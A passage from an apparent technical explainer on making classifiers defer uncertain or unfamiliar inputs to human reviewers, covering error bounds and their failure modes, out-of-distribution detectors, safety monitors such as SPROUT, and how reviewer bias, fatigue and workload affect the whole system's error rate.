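*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) uses the same formula to plan tests of car detectors. Dividing 3 by the limit gives a quick approximation. Only automated decisions count toward the 2,995 required, so at 80% coverage the builder needs 3,744 labelled inputs (2,995 / 0.8).

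A single error raises the requirement by more than half:

| Errors in the test | Automated cases needed | Inputs needed at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 3,744 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 5,928 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 7,868 |

With one error in 2,995 cases, the upper bound is 0.16%, so the test fails. The builder can't keep adding cases until the system passes. A builder who plans to stop at 2,995 cases if there are no errors, and otherwise to continue to 4,742 and allow one error, has a 7.6% chance of passing a system whose true error rate is 0.1%. The builder has to choose the size of the test beforehand or divide δ between the two attempts.

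To pass reliably, a classifier must also have a selective risk well below the limit. A classifier with a true selective risk of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without an error. For a 90% chance of passing, its true selective risk has to be about 0.0035%.

These figures are for one threshold, fixed before the test. Choosing the threshold by binary search on the same data would raise the minimum to 5,558 automated cases, or 6,948 inputs. Choosing it on one set of data and testing it on another may require less data. The type of bound matters even more, since Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler and looser, would require about 1.5 million cases without an error.

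A 0.1% limit on the error rate may also be less strict than it sounds. Functional safety standards set their limits per hour, and at one automated decision per second, a 0.1% error rate allows 3.6 errors an hour.

### What voids the guarantee

All these calculations assume that the held-out cases and the future ones come from the same population. The high-probability methods also assume that the cases are independent. In practice, the guarantee can fail in four common ways.

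If the inputs change after the threshold is chosen, the error rate can exceed its limit more often than δ allows. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of cases with different error rates. They chose thresholds using the exact binomial bound, with a 10% limit on the error rate and a 10% allowed probability (δ) of exceeding it. When the held-out and test data both contained all six groups, the error rate never exceeded the limit in 100 trials. When they chose the threshold on three groups and tested it on the other three, the error rate exceeded the limit in 27 trials. Using the strictest threshold that any of the first three groups required reduced this to 1 trial, but also reduced coverage from 62% to 2%.

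The error rate can exceed its bound in new conditions even when the confidence score still separates right from wrong decisions as well as before. Patel and Jung studied a system that detects cars with laser sensors and discards uncertain detections. They chose a threshold in clear weather to keep the average share of wrong detections per frame below 10%. In rain that share was 17%, partly because 42% of detections were wrong before any were discarded, compared with 33% in clear weather. Checking only how well the score separated right from wrong detections would have missed the problem, since its AUROC was 0.86 in rain and 0.84 in clear weather.

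**The cases are not independent.** The 6,019 test frames in one of Patel and Jung's datasets come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Successive frames are half a second apart and show almost the same view. In the extreme case, where all 40 frames of a scene are right or wrong together, 2,995 frames without an error count as only about 75 independent cases. This raises the upper bound on the error rate from 0.1% to 3.9%. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, neither of their datasets was large enough to show even a 1% limit. The result for rain treats frames as independent, and the recordings could not confirm it either.

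**The builder tunes the system on the test data.** If the builder changes the threshold, the score or the classifier after seeing the test results, the correction for multiple tests has to count this as another attempt. If a team builds 20 versions, each with a true selective risk of exactly 0.1%, and tests each on its own 2,995 cases, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

The bound applies to disagreement with the labels, so the labels have to be far more accurate than the error limit. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect classifier has only about a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without an apparent error. Labels that repeat the classifier's mistakes, for example because the annotators saw its answers first, are more dangerous. If they hide half of the errors, a test that seems to show an error rate below 0.1% shows only that it is below 0.2%.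 Mistakes can also be hard to count afterwards. Patel and Jung's system accepted 1,536 detections that matched no annotation, which counted as errors, but some may have been real cars that the annotators missed.

### What methods for shifted data can restore

If the builder knows how the inputs have changed, weighting the held-out cases can restore the guarantee. Suppose night images make up 10% of the held-out data but 50% of the images in use. Each night image then counts five times and each day image 0.56 times. If selective risk is 0.5% by day and 4% at night, with equal coverage, the unweighted data give an estimate of 0.85% and the weighted data give the correct 2.25%. This assumes covariate shift, meaning the mix of inputs changes but an image with a given appearance keeps the same chance of belonging to each class. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved in 2022 that conformal risk control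 works with known weights, and Bai and Jin extend their average guarantees to covariate shift.

In practice the weights are rarely known. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) prove that if a builder knows only a maximum for the weights, no method can guarantee both a limit on selective risk and a minimum coverage for every such shift, however much data it has. A guarantee is possible if the builder divides the inputs into groups in advance and only the proportions of the groups change. The method then needs labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled data from the new one.

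Even so, having to estimate the weights makes guarantees much rarer. In 1,024 simulated settings, the method could give a guarantee in 583 when it had the exact weights but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. It never exceeded a limit it had guaranteed. In a further test, which moved a question-answering system from one collection of questions to one based on news articles, the method gave no guarantee. That result is still useful, because the builder then knows to collect labelled data from the new setting.

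Patel and Jung propose testing the old threshold on data from the new condition. The test has three main outcomes: the system meets the error limit there, it doesn't, or there are too few data to tell. When frames were counted as independent, the thresholds that met a 1% limit after a change of conditions kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A builder therefore needs to recheck coverage as well as the error rate.

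*Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from earlier impossibility results that a guarantee under arbitrary changes requires either assumptions about the change or the freedom to abstain. Weighting can't help with a kind of input missing from the held-out data, because there are no cases to give more weight to.

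## Catching inputs unlike the training data

Since an error bound doesn't cover unknown inputs, the system needs a separate way to recognise and defer them.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

The tumour with the faulty perimeter reading got a near-maximum score because it lay far from the line. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the same thing happens in ReLU networks, a very common family of neural networks. A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into a finite number of regions, within each of which every logit is a linear function of the input.

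With two measurements, the regions are polygons on a chart, and the outermost ones stretch to infinity. The proof follows a point that moves away from the origin in a straight line:

1. After some distance, the point enters an outer region and never leaves it.
2. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate.
3. Unless two classes share exactly the same rate, one logit pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows without limit.
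4. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the probability of that class approaches 1.

Suppose that in one outer region the malignant logit is x + y and the benign logit is 0, where x and y are the two measurements on a standardised scale. No tumour in the training data has a value above 3.

| Measurements (x, y) | Gap between logits | Probability of malignant |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
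| (2, 2) | 4 | 0.98 |
| (10, 10) | 20 | 0.999999998 |

The last tumour is far outside the data, but no useful probability threshold would defer it. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to recalibrate a network, only increases the distance at which the probability gets close to 1.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so it doesn't apply directly to images, although networks often make overconfident predictions on unfamiliar images too. An older design, the radial basis function network, avoids this problem because it scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples, and an input far from all of them gets about the same probability for every class. Hein and colleagues call finding a similar guarantee for other neural networks an important open problem. Builders therefore usually add a separate detector for unfamiliar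 inputs.

### How the main detectors work

A detector computes a novelty score for each input and defers the input if the score is too high. Since builders rarely have a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs, they can set the threshold using familiar ones, for example so that the detector flags 5% of them.

One family of detectors compares a new image's features, the list of numbers the network computes before the logits, with those of the training images. The builder stores the features of every training image, and the detector uses the distance from the new image's features to, say, the tenth nearest stored list as its score. Another version needs less memory and computation because it stores only the average and spread of the features for each class. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the spread into account, so a difference of 5 counts as 5 in a direction where the features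 usually vary by 1, but only 0.5 where they vary by 10. Both versions miss novelty that the features don't reflect. If a network tells road signs apart by shape alone, a sign in the wrong colour may have ordinary features.

Density detectors estimate how common inputs like the new one are in the training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana list several ways to do this, from mixtures of bell curves to specialised neural networks. The estimates can be badly wrong. Hein and colleagues cite two studies in which such models gave high densities to inputs unlike the training data.

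The energy score needs only the logits:

energy = −log(sum over all classes of exp(logit))

Familiar inputs tend to produce a large top logit and therefore a low energy. Logits of 10, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.9999, and so do logits of 2, −8 and −8, because the gaps between the logits are the same. But the energies are −10 and −2, so the second input looks less familiar. The energy score can still fail far from the training data. In the tumour example, the malignant logit grows with distance, so the energy falls from about −2 at (1, 1) to −20 at (10, 10), which makes the faulty reading look extremely familiar.

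Reconstruction detectors use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an input and then rebuild it. It might compress 40 measurements into 10 numbers and expand them back to 40. An autoencoder trained only on familiar inputs should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector scores each input by the distance between the original and the rebuilt version. The score is less reliable for complex images, and the autoencoder can rebuild a simple image well even when it is unfamiliar.

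A builder can change the classifier itself by adding sample outliers, which belong to none of the classes, to its training data and penalising confident predictions on them. Hein and colleagues used noise, made from scrambled or random pixels, for half of the training images. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs. But the network could still be very confident about images close to the noise, so they added a step that searches around each noise image for the most confident prediction and penalises it. Other researchers use real photographs as outliers. The sample outliers may not resemble the inputs the classifier later receives, and training on them doesn't guarantee the best detector. In a comparison of 34 methods, *RankOOD* (2025) reports that its own method, based on how the network ranks the classes, beat every outlier-trained method at detecting grossly different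 images on two datasets.

### Slight and gross differences

Benchmarks mix familiar images with images from another collection. The AUROC is then the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) gives these results for a detector built on a model that matches images with text:

| Familiar images | Slightly different images | AUROC | Grossly different images | AUROC |
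|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO, objects from other classes | 0.842 | Textures | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.842 | Handwritten digits | 0.9997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.918 | Handwritten digits | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.842 is weak for a safety check, even though telling digits from photographs is essentially a solved problem. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC that flags 5% of familiar images would catch only about 41% of unfamiliar ones. With an AUROC of 0.967, it would catch about 83%.

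Plain confidence, measured as the highest class probability, does worse, and it is sometimes worse at detecting grossly different images than slightly different ones. In *AOE* (2026), which includes it as a baseline, its AUROC for a network trained on CIFAR-100 was 0.803 for slightly different images and 0.778 for grossly different ones.

The best detector also depends on the kind of novelty. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares many detectors on one network trained on ImageNet, including these three:

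| Detector | Plants and animals | Textures | Varied photographs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.884 | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.906 | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.693 | 0.743 |

Mahalanobis distance was the best of the three methods on textures and by far the worst on plants and animals. A builder who expects dirty lenses should probably choose a different method from one who expects new species.

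Researchers don't use the labels "near" and "far", for slight and gross differences, consistently either. This study counts the plant and animal photographs, from the iNaturalist collection, as far from ImageNet, while the introduction *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists the same collection as near. Comparing results for a named collection is safer than comparing averages for all collections labeled "near" or "far".

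### Building checks around the classifier

A detector is usually one part of a larger arrangement. Khokhar and colleagues describe several, which differ in the information they use:

| Arrangement | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input checker | Examines the input before the classifier runs | Normal-looking inputs that this classifier gets wrong |
| Output checker | Examines the class probabilities | Confident errors |
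| Wrapper | Defers if the input or output check fails, and may also examine the classifier's internals | Errors that pass every check |
| Fallback chain | Passes a case to the next classifier whenever the current one defers | Confident errors early in the chain, since the later classifiers never run |
| Voting | Runs several checked classifiers and requires a set number to agree | Errors they share |
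| Stacking | Trains another classifier to combine the answers and deferrals | Combinations unlike those in its training data |

Experiments on network intrusions show how much a check depends on the classifier behind it. A fifth of the test traffic came from attack types left out of the training data. The input checker was itself a trained classifier, and the output checker deferred any prediction with a probability below 0.8.

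| Classifier | Check | Deferral rate | Error rate without check | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Input | 22.2% | 12.3% | 2.6% |
| Random forest | Output | 0.1% | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| Naive Bayes | Input | 22.2% | 26.9% | 25.3% |
| Logistic regression | Input | 22.2% | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| Logistic regression | Output | 62.1% | 24.5% | 1.7% |

The input checker deferred the same 22.2% of traffic for every classifier because its decisions do not depend on the classifier. This removed most of the random forest's errors but few of the naive Bayes classifier's, which were mostly on traffic the checker classed as normal. The output checker did not help with the overconfident random forest, and it deferred most of the traffic for logistic regression. A wrapper with both checks reduced the residual error rate for logistic regression to 1.5% but deferred 72.3% of inputs.

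Khokhar and colleagues recommend putting the most cautious classifiers first in a fallback chain. One of their chains ended with a classifier that never deferred, so the chain never deferred either, even on unknown inputs. Voting left the fewest errors overall. Stacking was the only arrangement that also increased the number of correct answers, because on yes-or-no tasks it learned that a deferral by the other classifiers often meant an attack or a fault.

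Extra parts help only if they fail on different inputs. Across three datasets, one classifier with an output check was wrong on an average of 10.4% of inputs and another on 8.4%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on less than 1% of inputs. Both were wrong on about 6%, so requiring them to agree would remove far fewer errors than if they failed independently. Parts that use different information, such as an input check and an output check, are more likely to fail on different inputs. A builder should measure the share of inputs on which all parts fail, which Khokhar and colleagues call the double fault.

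Monitors can also use information from outside the classifier. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, study a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They distinguish monitors that detect novel inputs or likely errors from monitors that check operating conditions, which can compare the aircraft's position or the weather with the limits the system was designed for. Checking operating conditions can catch a landing outside those limits even if the image looks ordinary, but it misses an unusual image taken within them.

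*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes also checking whether the network's internal features include those its predictions normally rely on, because an image can look valid and produce a confident answer even when those features are absent.

### SPROUT

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, combine many of these signals in SPROUT, an open-source wrapper from the University of Florence. It needs only the inputs and class probabilities of the classifier it monitors, plus some training data to set up its measures. It has nine kinds of measure:

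- Two use the classifier's probabilities: the highest one and the entropy.
- Four use other classifiers trained on the same data, mainly to see whether they agree with the monitored one.
- Three use the input's place in the data: how many of its measurements fall outside their usual ranges, how well an autoencoder rebuilds it, and whether the monitored classifier gives its nearest training examples the same class.

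An input's nearest neighbours can all have the same label even when they are far from it. The faulty tumour reading is far from every training example, but its 19 nearest neighbours may all be malignant, which SPROUT would count as perfect agreement.

A second model, the adjudicator, uses these measures to decide whether to defer. For tabular data, the researchers trained it on the right and wrong predictions of nine types of classifier on 26 datasets, more than 13 million cases, and tested it on five other datasets, then repeated this with different splits. The adjudicator can move to a new task without retraining because it never uses the classifier's original inputs.

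SPROUT's best result was on a network intrusion dataset, where a logistic regression classifier was wrong on 22.63% of cases. SPROUT deferred 22.64% of cases and left no errors among the rest. Part of this gain probably came from the other classifiers. If they are much better than logistic regression, the owner could use one of them instead. SPROUT reduced an image classifier's residual error rate from 16.7% to 3.3% on photographs of food, but the improvement was small on flowers and facial expressions. Classification took four to five times as long with SPROUT.

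For tables of data, the measures based on other classifiers accounted for about 88% of the adjudicator's decisions, by a standard measure of importance, and the three based on the input's place in the data accounted for only 5%. The test cases came from the same datasets as the classifiers' training data, with no simulated unknown inputs, so there was little novelty to detect, and the low figure doesn't mean novelty checks are unnecessary.

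### Flagging novelty or flagging errors

A detector that flags every novel input defers even those the classifier would have got right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor's purpose is to discard wrong predictions, so tests should measure how well it catches those rather than novel inputs. They found in experiments that testing monitors on novelty detection can fail to identify the one that catches errors best.

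Suppose a classifier receives 900 familiar inputs and gets 45 wrong, and 100 novel inputs and gets 40 wrong. A perfect novelty detector defers all 100 novel inputs, including 60 the classifier got right, and leaves 45 errors. A perfect error detector defers 85 inputs and leaves no errors. But on a novelty benchmark the error detector would have an AUROC of only 0.675, because it passes 60 novel inputs and flags 45 familiar ones.

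Real error detectors are far from perfect, and they learn from errors on known data. Scholz, Hauer and colleagues trained a detector for a clothing-image classifier in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*. They ran the classifier on images it hadn't trained on, labelled each image by whether the classifier's loss was high, and trained a second network to predict that label from the image alone. This monitor can catch confident errors that a probability threshold would miss. It deferred 37% of the test images, and selective risk fell from 12.0% to 3.3%.

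The monitor deferred 889 of the 1,000 coats in the test and 773 of the 1,000 shirts, although the classifier was right on 742 of the coats and 645 of the shirts. The monitor had apparently learned which types of clothing were easy to confuse. Such a monitor may well pass an unfamiliar object that looks like a trouser leg, because the classifier almost never misclassified trousers.

Flagging unfamiliar inputs also flags errors when an input belongs to none of the classifier's classes, since every answer is then wrong. The two aims conflict when a familiar object appears in new conditions, such as a stop sign in fog, because the classifier may still be right. A builder with labelled examples of those conditions can count errors directly, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. Without such examples, deferring unfamiliar inputs to a human is more cautious, because nobody knows how often the classifier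 would be right, but it leads to unnecessary reviews.

### Combining both kinds of deferral

The simplest way to combine a novelty score with a confidence score is to give each its own threshold and automate a decision only if the input is familiar enough and the prediction confident enough. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested this on standard image benchmarks. Using a novelty score alongside the highest class probability helped considerably with images very different from the training data, but only marginally with slightly different ones.

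With the best thresholds, two scores can't do worse than one, because setting one threshold low enough turns that check off. But Li and colleagues calculate one of their main measures using the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, including its unknown inputs. A builder has to choose thresholds before seeing the unknown inputs, so results in practice may be worse.

Improving the detection of unfamiliar inputs can also weaken the detection of errors on familiar ones, or vice versa. When Li and colleagues trained a network on images pasted together from parts of others, it became better at recognising handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but its confidence scores separated errors from correct answers less well on familiar images.

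*Know When to Abstain* (2025) uses a single score that compares how typical an input is of the cases the classifier gets right with how typical it is of those it gets wrong. This removes the need to decide whether an input is novel or merely hard. It is less clear how the score behaves when an input resembles neither group, because the score is then a ratio of two very small numbers that are both hard to estimate.

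### Deliberately altered inputs

Good results on accidental novelty are weak evidence that a detector will catch inputs someone has altered on purpose. Nobody chose the benchmark images to fool a particular detector, whereas an attacker can look for changes that leave the classifier confident and the novelty score normal. Khokhar and colleagues note that many defences exist but none has yet proved effective in practice. If attacks are a realistic threat, the system needs separate tests by people who know how its detector works and try to get past it.

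## Organising and testing the human review

Thresholds and novelty detectors select the cases that go to a reviewer. The reviewer's accuracy on those cases determines whether the whole system makes fewer errors.

### The error rate of model and reviewer together

Every case ends with either an automated decision or a reviewer's decision, so the total error rate has two parts:

total error rate = coverage × selective risk + deferral rate × reviewer's error rate on deferred cases

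The first part is the residual error rate. Suppose a system decides 90% of cases with a selective risk of 1%, and the reviewers are wrong on 15% of the deferred tenth:

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 15% = 0.9% + 1.5% = 2.4%

If the model also decided the deferred cases and got 30% of them wrong, the total error rate would be 0.9% + 3.0% = 3.9%. Review therefore removes 1.5 percentage points of error. Review gives no benefit if the reviewers are also wrong on 30% of deferred cases, and if they are wrong more often, the system would do better without them.

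In this example the reviewers make more errors than the model, although they see only a tenth of the cases. Halving the model's selective risk would lower the overall error rate by 0.45 percentage points, while halving the reviewers' error rate would lower it by 0.75.

The builder has to measure the reviewers' error rate on deferred cases, because it can be much higher than their average. Reviewers who are wrong on 5% of all cases can be wrong on 15% of the deferred tenth if they are wrong on about 4% of the rest. Putting the 5% average into the formula would then predict a total error rate of only 1.4%, which is too low. The correct answers used for the measurement must not come from the reviewers themselves. Estimating a rate of 15% to within 3 percentage points takes about 540 deferred cases.

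### Hard for the model, hard for people

Cases that a model is likely to get wrong are often hard for people too. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied photographs from the Serengeti, taken by cameras triggered by movement or heat. The task was to say whether a photograph contained an animal. On a balanced set of images, individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. When the researchers set thresholds that deferred about 1% of images, the model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

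They then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred images. With no information from the model, these people were right on 58.4% of the images, not much better than guessing. Difficulty accounts for only part of the drop from 96.1%, because these were different people and the researchers had picked images so that the model was right on exactly half. But people tended to fail on the same images as the model. When the model's guess was hidden, participants were right on 66.3% of the images the model had got right and 50.5% of those it had got wrong.

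Reweighting those two figures to the model's real accuracy on deferred images gives an accuracy of about 60% for the participants, compared with 57.7% for the model. With reviewers like these, deferring 1% of the images would lower the total error rate by about 0.02 percentage points. Experienced volunteers might do better, but their 96.1% average is not enough to determine that.

### Whether to show the model's guess

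A reviewer who sees the model's guess may rely on it too much, which is called automation bias. Bondi and colleagues varied whether participants saw the model's guess and whether they were told that the model had deferred. Participants were most accurate, at 61.9%, when they were told only that the model had deferred, perhaps because they expected a hard image and looked more carefully. Seeing the guess lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over the conditions with and without the deferral message.

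Seeing only the guess raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong, compared with seeing no information. People also followed the guess more when they were unsure, which is a particular problem on deferred cases.

If those two effects stayed the same, showing the guess would start to help once the model was right on about 63% of deferred cases. In the worked example above, the model is right on 70%, so hiding the guess might be a small mistake there. The effects would probably change as reviewers learned how reliable the model was, so this estimate justifies running a test but not setting a rule.

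Reviewers who know a model has hidden its guess still work differently from how they work without a model. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician treated nine patients on paper, drawn from 45 real hospital cases of acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, one group saw all the model's predictions, and the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. Because no real deferral rule is perfect, the researchers also withheld some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld.

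The results below are for the conditions on which the system would withhold its prediction.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the lack of a prediction about a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still on screen may have drawn attention to the other diseases. The difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. The cases without AI always came first, so the order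 may have affected the results.

Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Prior use may not explain the difference, because the second group was also older and included more physicians.

Bondi's participants did better when told that the model had deferred, while these clinicians missed more. One likely reason is that Bondi's participants answered a single question about each photograph, so a deferral left no other predictions on the screen, whereas the clinicians saw some predictions and not others. A system that answers several questions about one case may be safer if it withholds all its answers whenever it withholds any, but a builder would have to test that too.

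These experiments undermine a shortcut used in most studies of deferral, which is to take old decisions that people made without a model and assume that the same people would decide the same way on deferred cases. A fair test has to give reviewers real deferred cases, with the screen and message they will see at work.

### Too many similar cases

Deferral also changes the mix of cases a reviewer sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a pneumothorax. If the condition was as rare in the test images as in the training images, it made up 12% to 16% of the images sent to reviewers.

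Deferral may help reviewers if it makes dangerous cases more common among those they review. In visual search, people miss more targets when targets make up a tenth or less of what they see. Pesenti and colleagues cite evidence of this prevalence effect among airport screeners and in mammography. But deferral can also make dangerous cases rarer. If an airport scanner mostly defers harmless pointed objects, the person checking them may get into the habit of waving them through and miss a weapon.

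The researchers found the opposite of the prevalence effect in their own experiment. They asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each, one saw 90% smooth galaxies and one saw 10%. People correctly sorted 72% of the smooth galaxies in the balanced group, but only 62% in the group where 90% were smooth. Accuracy on galaxies that were not smooth was also lower when they were the majority.

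This may be because people expected a mix of answers. After giving the same answer many times in a row, those in the lopsided groups were more likely to be wrong when they switched. Students do something similar on multiple-choice tests after answering B five times in a row. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the participants had no special training, received no feedback and didn't know the proportions. Judging a galaxy that fills the picture also differs from searching for a small tumour, which may go unseen.

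Predicting which class reviewers will get wrong more often is therefore hard. A builder can tell reviewers roughly what mix of classes to expect and measure their errors on each class separately. One way to measure them is to slip in old deferred cases whose answers are now known. If a team reviews 500 cases a day, adding 25 of these increases the workload by 5% and yields 500 checked decisions in 20 working days. The builder may need to overrepresent dangerous cases among them, or there will be too few to measure the error rate on that class.

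### How many reviewers a deferral rate needs

A system that receives 10,000 cases a day and defers 5% of them sends 500 to human review. At three minutes each, that is 25 hours of work, which takes five people if each spends six hours a day reviewing. If the inputs shift and the deferral rate doubles, the system needs nine people that same day to do 50 hours of review.

The three minutes must be the time for a deferred case, because deferral removes the quick ones. Bondi and colleagues estimate that their system would cut the time to review a month's photographs from 302 hours to 3. They allow ten seconds for every image in this estimate, although they put easy images at one second each. If easy images take one second, people would need about 33 hours to review everything, and deferring 1% of the images would leave about 8% of the work. The saving would still be large, but it would be about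 30 hours rather than 299.

Staffing for the average workload is not enough either, because cases arrive unevenly. A team with 25 staff hours a day for an average of 25 hours of work will fall behind after every busy morning and never fully catch up.

### When the queue is full

The builder should decide in advance what happens when more cases arrive than the reviewers can handle. Otherwise, the reviewers will hurry. Suppose a shift in the data doubles the deferrals to 1,000 a day and the team can properly review 500. On the 500 least certain cases, the model would be wrong 40% of the time and the reviewers 20%. On the other 500, the error rates would be 20% and 10%. These invented numbers average out to the 30% and 15% used earlier.

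| Rule | Wrong decisions per 1,000 deferred cases | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Let cases wait | 150 | The backlog grows by 500 cases a day |
| Review in order of arrival, and let the model decide the overflow | 225 | Some of the hardest cases get no review |
| Lower the threshold, so that only the least certain cases go to review | 200 | Selective risk rises |
| Review everything in half the time | 250, if haste raises the reviewers' error rate to 25% | Reviewers tire sooner |
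| Review the least certain cases and give the overflow a cautious default | 100, plus the unneeded defaults | Up to 500 needless stops, recalls or refusals a day |

Lowering the confidence threshold for deferral is better than reviewing cases in order of arrival, because reviewers then spend their time on the cases where they improve most on the model. Where the reviewers' advantage doesn't grow with the model's uncertainty, the system should rank cases by how much the reviewers are expected to improve on the model. Having reviewers work faster is better than lowering the threshold only if their error rate stays below 20%.

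Both rules that hand cases back to the model rely on error rates measured earlier, which may no longer hold. A queue often overflows because the inputs have changed, and then nobody knows whether the model would be wrong on 20% of the overflow or 60%. If a wrong decision could hurt someone, waiting or a cautious default is safer until someone has found out why the deferral rate rose. Waiting is only possible where delay does little harm, as with a loan application but not an obstacle on a track.

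### Reviewers who tire and reviewers who change

Reviewers' accuracy can change a good deal within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

Deferral itself adds to the reviewer's fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates a reviewer whose accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls as deferred cases accumulate, while cases the model decides add no fatigue. Under this assumption, sending a borderline case to review in the morning makes the reviewer slightly less accurate in the afternoon, so the best deferral rate is lower than a case-by-case comparison would suggest. The simulation leaves out short-term recovery, so it can't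 help with scheduling breaks.

Mou and colleagues let the deferral rule depend on the time and on the reviewer's recent record. They tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy over a session followed that of three real annotators.

| Whole system's accuracy | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral rule that ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
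| Rule that follows the reviewer's accuracy | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| The same rule without feedback on the reviewer's answers | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

In a replay of the annotators' actual answers, 200 from each, the gains were about the same size, although the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing how accuracy usually changes during a session, and very little from tracking each answer. A builder might therefore get most of the benefit from a simple timetable. Tracking each answer helped more when a reviewer departed from the usual pattern, for example when their accuracy dropped suddenly.

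A system like this responds to a tired reviewer by automating cases it would have deferred an hour earlier. Suppose the model is right on 70% of a certain kind of case, and the reviewer is right on 85% when fresh and 65% when tired. When the reviewer is tired, giving the case to the model lowers the chance of error from 35% to 30%, but a rested reviewer would lower it to 15%. An error bound calculated for one fixed threshold also stops applying once the threshold changes during the day. Where safety matters, shorter shifts are probably better than having a model take over from exhausted people. The researchers also acknowledge a privacy problem, since a running record of someone's errors could be used to monitor them.

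The available reviewers also change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) treats each case as a round in which the system sees who is available, picks the model or one of those reviewers, and finds out only whether the chosen answer was right. The paper proves an upper bound on regret, which is how much worse the system does than the best fixed rule of the same type would have done in hindsight. In general, the bound on average regret per case halves with every eightfold increase in the number of cases, or with every fourfold increase under a more favourable condition.

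The system sometimes has to assign cases at random to learn about reviewers it rarely uses. This is hard to accept in a hospital, because some patients would get their answer from a reviewer or model that the system predicts will do worse. The method also needs quick feedback on whether each answer was right, and a missed cancer can take years to discover. Testing a new reviewer on old cases with known answers takes longer to prepare but puts nobody at risk.

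### Medical screening

The largest studies of people and models deciding together are in medical screening, but most of them did not test deferral, because a radiologist still looked at every image.

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind researchers, was designed specifically for deferral. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes its two-stage training, which leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. CoDoC uses past cases to estimate whether the model or the clinicians are more likely to be right at each confidence score. Because cancers are rare, there are few cases near any given score, so CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores to keep a handful of cases from determining the thresholds.

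The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women at two English screening centres, with 39 months of follow-up. In the UK two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
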